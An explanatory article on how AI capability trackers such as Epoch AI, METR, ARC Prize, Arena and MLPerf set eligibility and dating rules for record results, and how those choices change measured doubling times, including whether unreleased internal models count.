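# Eligibility and dating rules for record AI results in trend datasets

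## What a table of record AI results contains

A table of record AI results lists AI systems, their scores on a test, and the date assigned to each score. Trackers, the organisations that keep these tables, use them to estimate how fast AI is improving. Four prominent trackers are Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers scores on many tests; METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete; ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract puzzle tests; and Arena, which ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. People outside the field also read the resulting charts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR's chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

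Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that lets a tracker compare AI systems. For instance, FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right.

Every chart of record AI results is built from rows that list a system, a score and a date. The score may summarize a lot of data. Nguyen and Fithian explain that each point on METR's chart comes from a larger table, which has one row for every attempt by a model at a task and records whether the attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a person. This data is reduced to one number per model before a trend is drawn.

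### Four steps from rows to a trend

1. The tracker admits or rejects each row. Its conditions for doing so are its eligibility rules. They settle, for example, whether an unreleased model counts, how much computation a system may spend on a task, and whether a developer's own report of a score is good enough.
2. The tracker dates the row. A company may announce a model in June, publish a paper about it in July and open it to the public in August. The choice among these events is the tracker's dating convention.
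3. The tracker puts the admitted rows in order of date and keeps the running maximum. A record result is a score higher than every eligible earlier score on the same measure. The frontier is the best eligible score up to each date, so on a chart it looks like a staircase that rises at each record and is flat in between.
4. The tracker fits a line to the record results and reads the rate of progress from its slope. Where the score grows by a steady percentage, the tracker first takes its logarithm, which turns steady growth into a straight line. The slope then gives the doubling time, the time in which a quantity growing at a steady rate doubles.

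Real trackers do not always follow this order or keep every step, and some fit the line to more than the record results. But the sequence makes it easier to see where people use judgement, which is mostly in the first two steps. Those choices matter more with a running maximum than with an average. Adding one very high row can mean that several later results no longer count as records, because they no longer beat everything before them, while adding one row to an average of fifty shifts it only slightly.

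A model can also be missing from the table because it was never measured, which looks the same on a chart as a deliberate exclusion. METR has limited capacity and skips some models. Its web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models. After the page's May 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 still had no entry.

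### One table, two frontiers

The six results below are invented. The score is the length of task, in minutes of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time.

| System | Score (minutes) | Announced | Public release | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | January 2025 | January 2025 | $4 |
| B | 20 | June 2025 | August 2025 | $20 |
| C | 40 | November 2025 | None | $50 |
| D | 15 | December 2025 | December 2025 | $2 |
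| E | 40 | February 2026 | March 2026 | $30 |
| F | 80 | April 2026 | None (selected partners only) | $200 |

Suppose one tracker admits every row and dates each by its announcement. Its record results are A, B, C and F. System D falls short of B and E only equals C, so neither sets a record. The frontier doubles every five months, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 minutes.

Another tracker includes only publicly released systems, meaning those that outsiders in general can use, and dates each one by its public release. This excludes systems C and F, leaving A, B and E as the record results, dated January 2025, August 2025 and March 2026. The doubling time is seven months. In April 2026, the frontier is 40 minutes under these rules and 80 minutes under the other tracker's broader rules.

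Both trackers have the same six scores, and neither contains a mistake. System B is a record in both, but its dates are two months apart. System E is a record only in the tracker that excludes System C. Eligibility and dating therefore both contribute to the gap between five months and seven, and a reader who sees only the finished lines cannot tell how much each contributes.

### How METR computes a time horizon

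The invented scores are modelled on METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To work out how long each task takes, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two successes of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timing, an expert's value is used instead.

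METR then joins the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop, and launches six independent runs at each task. To the successes and failures it fits a curve, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, write as

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When a task's human time t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other quantity, β, governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

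The result measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

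Kwa and colleagues then plotted each model's horizon against the date its developer first publicly announced it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. For models from 2019 to early 2025, they found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two ends of the series provide a rough check. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. That is an increase of about 3,300 times, or between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years, at roughly 190 days each. The fitted line gives a slower pace because it also uses the models in between, and o3 lies above it. Epoch AI has since documented faster growth on several measures from about 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared.

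Doublings in task length need not be equally hard to achieve, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how the difficulty of tasks for AI systems varies with the time humans take to complete them, and their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their estimate affects how much a reader should infer from any one stretch of the trend line.

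### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers a limited range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it, and within a few years, sometimes months, strong ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of general capability, covers a wider range by linking benchmarks through the models they share. For example, if an older model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a newer model has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects the two models, and through them the easy benchmark to the hard one. With enough overlaps, a statistical fit can place every model and every benchmark on one scale.

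The formula resembles METR's. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch. Epoch AI has no such outside measure and must infer all three quantities together from the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

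The scale's starting point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score means little except in comparison with other scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The scale is meant to be linear, so the trend is measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time. Ho and colleagues fitted their trend only to the running maximum, meaning models that were state of the art when they came out.

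To be included in the index, a model needs scores between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks, after Epoch AI corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and excludes models released before 2023 because the data are sparse. If a model has taken the same benchmark under several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, the index uses its highest score. The fit does not use release dates.

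Scores on both measures can change long after a model's release. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly shift the score of another. In 2026 it also replaced its fitting method with a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The same year, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models (METR, 2026). The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so it changed the trend line without any change to eligibility or dates.

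### Three questions behind one chart

Whether a rule is good depends on what the reader wants to know, and people use these charts to answer at least three different questions.

One purpose of the table is to show what AI can do at all. Someone worried about dangerous abilities inside a laboratory has little reason to ignore a result just because the public cannot use the model or because the result took an enormous amount of computation. The broad rules in the invented example suit this purpose better. A tracker should admit system F and date it as early as the evidence allows, since the ability existed by then regardless of who had access to it.

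An employer deciding what staff could do with AI next month needs to know which systems the public can use. Systems C and F are irrelevant for this purpose, and the relevant date is the day of public release. METR's published list best fits this need, because METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers public models. The match is imperfect because the original METR paper uses announcement dates.

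What AI can do at a reasonable price matters for how widely people will use it, but neither METR's horizon nor the ECI is designed to measure this. METR checks that a model had a large enough budget of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, and Epoch AI keeps a model's best score across levels of effort. Both choices suit a measure of ability, but they allow expensive results to count. A tracker interested in price would need a ceiling. With a limit of $5 per task and public release required, the record results in the invented table are A and D. System D, which is not a record under either of the other sets of rules, sets the frontier in April 2026 at 15 minutes.

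Such a tracker would also need a column, which the table lacks, for the date when a system's cost falls below the limit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. If the developer of system B cut its cost from $20 to $4 per task in February 2026, B would become the record under the $5 limit in that month, eight months after its announcement and six after its public release.

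## How inclusion and dating rules change a measured rate

Eligibility and dating rules affect a trend line through simple arithmetic. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's chart uses release dates only to plot the time horizons, not to estimate them. METR also fits each model's curve separately, so an analyst can redate a model or drop it from the chart without changing any other model's score.

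In what follows, y is the base-2 logarithm of the score, so each step of 1 is one doubling. If a score of 10 minutes is y = 0, then 20 minutes is 1, 40 minutes is 2 and 80 minutes is 3. The frontier at date t is

M(t) = the highest y among eligible results dated t or earlier

If the frontier rises by n doublings in W months, the doubling time is W/n. For example, six doublings in 24 months give a doubling time of 4.0 months.

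The "true" date of an invented result is the month when a system first reached that score, even if only the developer knew. The recorded date is the one in the tracker's table, and the delay is the time between the two dates.

### A constant delay

Suppose systems reach 10, 20 and 40 minutes in months 0, 4 and 8, and the tracker records each one three months late, in months 3, 7 and 11. The recorded results are still four months apart, so the line moves three months to the right and its slope stays the same. In general, if M(t) is the actual frontier at date t and every result is recorded L months late, the recorded frontier at date t is M(t − L).

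A fixed delay does not affect the measured rate, but it lowers the level shown on the chart at any given date, and lowers it more when progress is faster. With a delay of L months and a doubling time of T months, the recorded frontier is the true one multiplied by 2 to the power −L/T. A three-month delay leaves the recorded frontier at about 74% of the true level at the 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper, and at about 56% at the roughly 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026.

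METR warns that it can take a long time to publish a result after it starts measuring a model. This wait does not move the model's point to a later date, because METR plots each model by the model's own date rather than the date of the measurement. It only leaves the most recent part of the chart temporarily incomplete.

### A delay that changes over time

Let the delay be L0 months at the start and let it change by k months for every month that passes. A system that truly reaches its score in month t then has the recorded date

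t + L0 + kt = L0 + (1 + k)t

Two events that are T months apart in reality are therefore (1 + k)T months apart in the table, and

measured doubling time = true doubling time × (1 + k)

The starting delay L0 drops out, as a constant delay should. Only the change matters.

Take a true doubling time of 4.8 months, and suppose that the delay falls from 6 months to 2 over 24 months. The delay shrinks by 4 months in 24, so k is −1/6, and the measured doubling time is 4.8 × 5/6 = 4.0 months. The individual results look like this:

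| Score (minutes) | Month truly reached | Delay (months) | Month recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 160 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 320 | 24 | 2.0 | 26 |

If the delay between a result and its recorded date shrinks by four months, five doublings that took 24 months span only 20 months in the table, and the measured doubling time is 4 months instead of 4.8. If the delay instead grew from 2 months to 6, the same doublings would span 28 months, and the measured doubling time would be 5.6 months.

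The recorded results in the table lie exactly on a straight line on a log scale, so a good fit is not evidence that delays stayed constant. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that METR fitted its original line by linear regression to the 15 of 28 models that METR labelled state of the art, with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.) This is good evidence that the plotted numbers grew steadily, but a steadily shrinking delay would produce an equally straight line with the wrong slope.

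In the example, the delay would reach zero after 36 months and could shrink no further, so the measured doubling time would return to 4.8 months. If the delay had also stayed at 6 months for some years before it began to fall, the chart would show progress speeding up when the delay started to fall and slowing down when it reached zero, even though the systems improved at the same pace throughout.

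Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If delays had shrunk as in the invented table, a true rate of 0.46 would have been measured as 0.55. There is no sign that delays shrank by that much, but an error of 0.09 would be nearly as large as the 0.10 between the estimate and the lower end of the interval. Collecting more scores would not remove such an error, because it comes from the dates.

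A tracker can also change the delay by accident. If it dates older rows by a late event, such as a paper's publication, and newer rows by an early event, such as an announcement, the average delay falls partway through the series and the measured rate rises.

Irregular delays can change which results count as records. Suppose one system is ready in month 3 but enters the table in month 8, while a better one is ready in month 6 and enters in month 7. The older system never counts as a record because a better result is already in the table when it is added.

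### A method admitted partway through

Some methods raise the score of almost any system, such as letting it work for longer or giving it better tools. Suppose that the frontier would double six times in 24 months without a certain method, and that the method is worth one extra doubling. If the tracker starts to admit it halfway through, the frontier rises by seven doublings in the same 24 months. The measured doubling time falls from 4.0 months to 24/7, or about 3.4. In general, if the method adds g doublings,

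measured doubling time = W / (n + g)

A one-off gain looks more like a lasting acceleration when the measurement window is short. Over 12 months that include the change, there would be three ordinary doublings and the extra one, for a doubling time of 3.0 months. Over 48 months, there would be twelve ordinary doublings and the extra one, for a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

The timing of the gain within the window also matters, at least for a tracker that fits a line to all the records instead of comparing the two ends. If the records are numerous and evenly spread, and the method comes in after a fraction p of the window, a least-squares fit counts a gain of g doublings as 6p(1 − p) × g doublings. A gain of one doubling halfway through the window counts as 1.5 doublings, and the fitted doubling time is 3.2 months. If the same gain comes nine-tenths of the way through, it counts as only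 0.54 of a doubling, and the fitted doubling time is about 3.7 months.

Whether the faster rate is a mistake depends on when the method became available. If researchers invented it in month 12, the extra doubling is real progress, though readers should not expect it to recur every two years. If the method had been available all along and the tracker only began to accept it in month 12, the extra doubling comes from the rule. The tracker could avoid this by applying the method to the older systems too, since a gain of one doubling at every date raises the whole line without changing its slope. Likewise, reporting the best of several variants of a model affects the slope only if the practice becomes more common or produces larger gains over time.

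Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025, but adds that the data also fit a one-time jump when OpenAI's o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical average. The comparison between the two years also depends on how models are dated. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Redwood Research used public release dates, which put o3's gain in 2025, whereas preview dates would have put it in 2024.

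With more months of data, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models had brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four measures it examined. A one-off jump alone now looks like an incomplete explanation, at least for programming and mathematics, where those three measures are concentrated.

These effects compound. In the earlier example, a shrinking delay fit five true doublings into 20 months of the table. If a single favourable change in eligibility adds the extra doubling, the table shows six doublings in 20 months. Together, the two effects reduce the doubling time from 4.8 months to a measured 3.3, which makes progress look 44% faster.

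### A looser eligibility rule

If a tracker loosens its eligibility rule and changes nothing else, the frontier cannot fall at any date, because every result that was eligible before is still eligible and adding results cannot lower the highest value. However, a looser rule does not necessarily give a faster measured rate of progress.

Suppose that under a strict rule the frontier rises from 10 minutes in month 0 to 640 minutes in month 24. That is six doublings, or one every 4.0 months. The tracker then admits results that used far more computation, which raise the frontier by two doublings in month 0, to 40 minutes, but by only one in month 24, to 1,280 minutes. The frontier now doubles only five times over the same 24 months, so the doubling time lengthens to 4.8 months.

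Write u for the number of doublings that the looser rule adds at a given date. This is never negative. Measured from one end of the window to the other, the slope changes by

(u at the end − u at the start) / W

doublings per month, which can be positive, negative or zero. To predict the direction, a reader needs to know when the newly admitted results would have helped most. Expensive methods might have helped early systems more, for instance because later systems had less to gain from them.

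In the invented table of systems A to F, the broader rules gave the faster trend, partly because system F raised the frontier at the very end. Broader rules seem to have had a similar effect on a recent estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

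A looser rule is guaranteed not to lower the frontier only if the scores and dates stay fixed. Revising the scores can lower some points and raise others, which changes the slope by the same arithmetic. This happened in January, when METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, or about 1.2 and 0.6 doublings. Those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, or about 0.6 and 0.15 doublings. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

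The sets of models behind those two figures also differ somewhat, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time from 2019 onward stayed at 196 days. For that comparison, METR kept the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which anchor the early end of the trend line.

### The leverage of the newest record

Comparing the first and last records ignores everything in between, so trackers usually fit a line by least squares. This method picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. If x is a record's date and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and log scores, the slope is

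slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where Σ means a sum over all the records. The important part for present purposes is (x − x̄), the distance of a record from the average date. A change in a record's score affects the slope in proportion to that distance, so records at the two ends have the most influence.

If eight records are set three months apart, from month 0 to month 21, and each is one doubling above the last, their average date is month 10.5. The newest record is 10.5 months from that average and the fourth is only 1.5 months from it, so an error in the newest score changes the slope of the fitted line seven times as much as an equal error in the fourth. Raising the newest score by one doubling raises the line at that record's date by 0.42 of a doubling, while the same change to the fourth score raises the line at its date by 0.13. Statisticians call this effect of a point on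 the line at its own date its leverage.

Changing a record's date can also change the measured rate. The eight records lie exactly on a straight line with a doubling time of 3.0 months. Suppose the tracker changes only the newest record's date, from month 21 to month 23, perhaps because it counts the public release instead of the announcement. The slope falls about 6%, from 0.333 doublings per month to 0.314, and the doubling time rises to about 3.2 months. Dating the fourth record two months later instead would change the slope by only about 0.1%. Dating the oldest record two months later would raise the slope by about 5%, because the same seven doublings would span less time.

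The newest record often has the least certain score. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two point estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the interval is far too wide to support a rate based on this pair alone.

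Even a fit to several records would be sensitive to an interval that wide. If the last of the eight invented records had the same relative uncertainty, moving its score from the bottom of the interval to the top would shorten the fitted doubling time from about 3.3 months to about 2.5.

According to METR, the strongest model is hard to measure precisely because it is nearest the upper end of the available tasks. Fewer results constrain its curve, so the choice of analysis matters more. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changed the estimates for most other models by 5 to 10%.

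This sensitivity fades as new records arrive. If the invented series grows from eight records to twelve at the same spacing, an error in the eighth score has only about an eighth of its former effect on the slope, because that record is now closer to the average date and the line is fitted to more points. A rate calculated in the week after a major release is therefore less stable than one calculated a year later that includes the same model.

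A long series also makes the slope less sensitive to any one record. Although the oldest record has high leverage too, METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, argues that its long-run slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Those values are more than two and a half doublings apart, but the gap is small compared with the range of METR's horizons, which span several orders of magnitude. METR considers the long-run slope much more important than the exact horizon of any one model.

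### Periods with many releases

An ordinary least-squares fit gives every record the same weight, regardless of the time since the previous one. A year with twelve records therefore has more influence on the line than a year with two. This affects the measured rate only if the pace of progress changes, because under perfectly steady progress all the records lie on the same line.

Suppose the frontier doubles every six months in the first year and every three months in the second. That is six doublings in 24 months, or an average of 4.0 months each. A least-squares line also gives 4.0 months if a record arrives every three months throughout. It gives about 3.8 if records arrive every six months in the slow year and every month in the fast one, and about 4.2 if those frequencies are swapped. Ability at each date is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of how often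 developers released something in each year.

Eligibility rules affect this weighting because they change how many records fall in each period. If a tracker admits minor variants of a model, a developer that releases several small updates may contribute several points where another contributes one. A strict record rule also makes the fit sensitive to near-ties, because it includes a model just above the previous best and excludes one just below it. In its note on limitations, METR says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best, given how imprecise the estimates are.

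Weighting every day equally, instead of every record, solves the problem of crowded periods but can make growth look too fast when records become more frequent. The frontier's value on each day is usually set by carrying the latest record forward until the next one. With six months between records, that value is on average three months out of date. With two months between them, it is one month out of date. If the gaps shrink from six months to two over 24 months, the average staleness falls by two months, so the chart shows 26 months of progress in 24. A true doubling time of 4.8 months would then come out as about 4.4. For this reason, one of Epoch AI's four ways of preparing its data draws a straight line between successive records instead of carrying each one forward.

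## Whether unreleased and internal models count

Systems C and F in the invented table had high scores but no public release, and excluding them helped raise the doubling time from five months to seven. Real trackers must also decide whether to count unreleased models. An AI company normally has a working model for some time before outsiders can use it, and it may keep other models for its own staff indefinitely. The four main trackers all give priority to models that outsiders can use, but they differ in how they treat models that are awaiting release and models that are never released.

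### Access rules at the main trackers

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others. In its own runs, it can only score models it has access to, so it has no data on models that companies used only internally. It gives as examples PaLM and Gopher, large language models that Google and DeepMind built in the early 2020s. Their absence does not affect the ECI, which starts with models from 2023. For benchmarks that other organisations run, Epoch AI takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources and records the source of each. It does not need access to the model to do this, so an internal model's score could in principle enter the dataset this way.

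Epoch AI also keeps a database of 3,731 AI models that records facts such as their size and the computation used to train them. This database does include models the public cannot use, which it labels "Unreleased". Other labels cover models with downloadable weights, those accessible through a programming interface (API), and those available only through a hosted service. The database and the benchmark runs can have different rules because a paper may be enough to establish how a company trained a model, while a benchmark run needs the model itself. An analyst can use the labels to draw a trend with or without unreleased models, but would first have to look up the access status of about 850 entries that have no label.

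METR's list of time horizons is for public models, but METR measures some models before they are public. In describing how it runs evaluations, METR mentions setting up access controls for non-public models, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. The results stay off the list until the model is public, so METR may know more than its chart shows, and a model that is never released will normally never appear. In May 2026, however, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

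Under the ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy*, the verified leaderboard covers public models from sources the foundation trusts. A company that offers its model through a commercial API must also have gross revenue of more than $10 million a month, so the policy can exclude a model that anyone can use. The foundation reasons that a company with that much business is under commercial pressure to build models that work well in general, which discourages tuning them to a benchmark. Systems that do not qualify can go on a separate community leaderboard, where the foundation does not normally verify scores.

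The foundation also tests unreleased models. It publishes their scores no later than 30 days after the public release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer embargo. If the model is already public, the foundation has 30 days from the end of the test. The policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so its scores could never appear on the leaderboard.

Arena has the most detailed rule. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives four ways for a model to qualify as publicly available. Its weights can be open, it can have a public API with clear pricing and documentation, or it can be part of a widely accessible service such as ChatGPT. The fourth way is early access on Arena's own site, which has several conditions:

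- The developer must promise in public that general access will follow within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it intends to release. Meta's Llama 4 had shown the need for this in 2025, when the version on Arena differed from the one the company released.
- It must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

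Arena marks the score as preliminary until the official release. If the developer breaks one of these conditions, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate the model.

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena without listing them. Each model gets an anonymous label, and visitors vote on its answers as usual. Once the model has enough votes for a stable rating, which takes at least 1,000, Arena privately gives the developer the result and removes the model. A developer may test several variants and can withdraw any of them early, whereas Arena always finishes testing a public model once it has started and publishes the score. A company can therefore compare several candidates and release only the one voters rated highest. If it releases one, Arena treats the earlier votes as preliminary evidence and waits for enough new votes on the public version.

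### MLPerf's labelled categories

A tracker can also admit unreleased systems and label them as such. The industry consortium MLCommons does this by sorting results into three categories in MLPerf, its set of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLPerf mostly tests chips and their software, but the companies that make them have the same incentive as AI developers to publicise a result before customers can buy the product.

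*Available* systems are ones that customers can buy or rent. A system must have a price, public evidence that it is on offer, and at least one outside customer who has already received or rented it. Other customers must also be able to get it without special "early access" approval, so an AI model open only to selected partners would not count as available.

In MLPerf, *Preview* systems are not yet available but soon will be. The company submitting one commits to submitting it again as Available in the next round, or in the first round after 140 days if that is later. The second result must be at least as good as the first, allowing for noise. If the company misses the deadline or the second result falls short, MLPerf marks the original result as invalid.

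*Research, Development, or Internal* systems meet neither the Available nor the Preview standard, and companies make no promise to sell them. However, their components cannot be resubmitted as Available until the round after next or until 221 days have passed, whichever is later. This discourages companies that expect to start selling soon from using the category to avoid the Preview commitment.

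MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still uses all three categories. In the November 2024 training round, several companies submitted Preview results on new chips that were due to be generally available by the next round, according to AIwire's *New MLPerf Training v4.1 Benchmarks Highlight Industry's Focus on New Systems* (2024). insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that all 12 processors in the June 2025 training round were in the Available category, and that five of them had become publicly available since the previous round.

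MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to identify any difference in category in the main text, table or figure, so that the labels are kept when people quote the results. For example, a company that presents its laboratory prototype as faster than a rival's product must state that its own system is a prototype.

The table below applies the rules to a model its developer has announced but will not release until next week, and to one its developer will never release. The MLPerf row treats each model as if it were a computer system.

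| Tracker | Does the announced model appear now? | Does the internal model ever appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, own benchmark runs | Only if Epoch AI can run it | No |
| Epoch AI, model database | Yes, as "Unreleased" | Yes, as "Unreleased", if enough is known |
| METR | No | No |
| ARC Prize | Not necessarily; the deadline is 30 days after release | Not on the verified leaderboard |
| Arena | Yes, as preliminary, if visitors can use it on the site | No, though the developer can test it anonymously |
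| MLPerf | Yes, as Preview | Yes, as Research, Development, or Internal |

MLPerf's approach would transfer only partly to AI models. A Preview category suits a model with a release date, and Arena's preliminary scores already work similarly, with a limit of two weeks instead of 140 days. A company with no plans to release a model could not make the Preview commitment, so its result would remain in the internal category with no later check. A tracker that includes Preview results in its frontier may also have to remove a record later, which would lower the frontier retroactively.

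### Arguments for and against admitting internal results

The main argument for admitting internal results is that a model can have large effects without being public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies also use their internal models to help build the next ones, so a chart of public models would be late to show how quickly AI is speeding up its own development.

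However, outsiders cannot repeat measurements of an internal model. If Epoch AI runs a public model and gets a surprising score, another group can run the same model and look for the mistake. With an internal model, everyone has to rely on the developer or on whoever the developer gives access to it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including Anthropic's own test suites for AI research and an internal survey of how staff used its models.

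Giving an outside evaluator access under a confidentiality agreement partly solves the problem of verifying internal results. The evaluator can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, so readers depend on two organisations instead of one. MLPerf goes further for computer systems by requiring every company that submits results to review at least one other submission, and rivals have good reason to look for errors. AI developers would be reluctant to open unreleased models to their competitors because the details could help those competitors catch up.

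Developers also choose which internal results to disclose. A tracker meant only to record what AI systems can do can tolerate some of this selection. If a company runs ten honest tests and reports the best, the result still shows that at least one of its systems reached that score, although some of the lead may be luck. If the company withholds the result of a better system, the estimated frontier will be too low, but excluding all internal results would make it lower still. A selective set of internal results can therefore give a better estimate of the frontier's level than none.

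Selective disclosure is a bigger problem for estimating the rate of progress. If companies said little about their internal models in 2023 and a great deal in 2026, a tracker that included every disclosed result would raise only the recent end of its trend. To avoid this, the tracker would need to obtain internal results from the earlier years too, or show internal models as a separate series. The second option is easier, and it lets readers see how much of a trend depends on the internal models.

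Developers' own tests may also overstate their models' capabilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its models' ECI scores compared with Epoch AI's independent evaluations. This would bias the trend's slope only if the company's effort on those benchmarks grew over time. METR has considered the opposite possibility, described below, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

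A company can fairly summarize its internal evidence in more than one way. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the figure was so close to two.

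### The gap between internal and public models in late 2026

The most detailed outside examination of internal models so far is METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed data on staffing, training computation and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

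Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across different reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's conclusion is narrower, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define and score.

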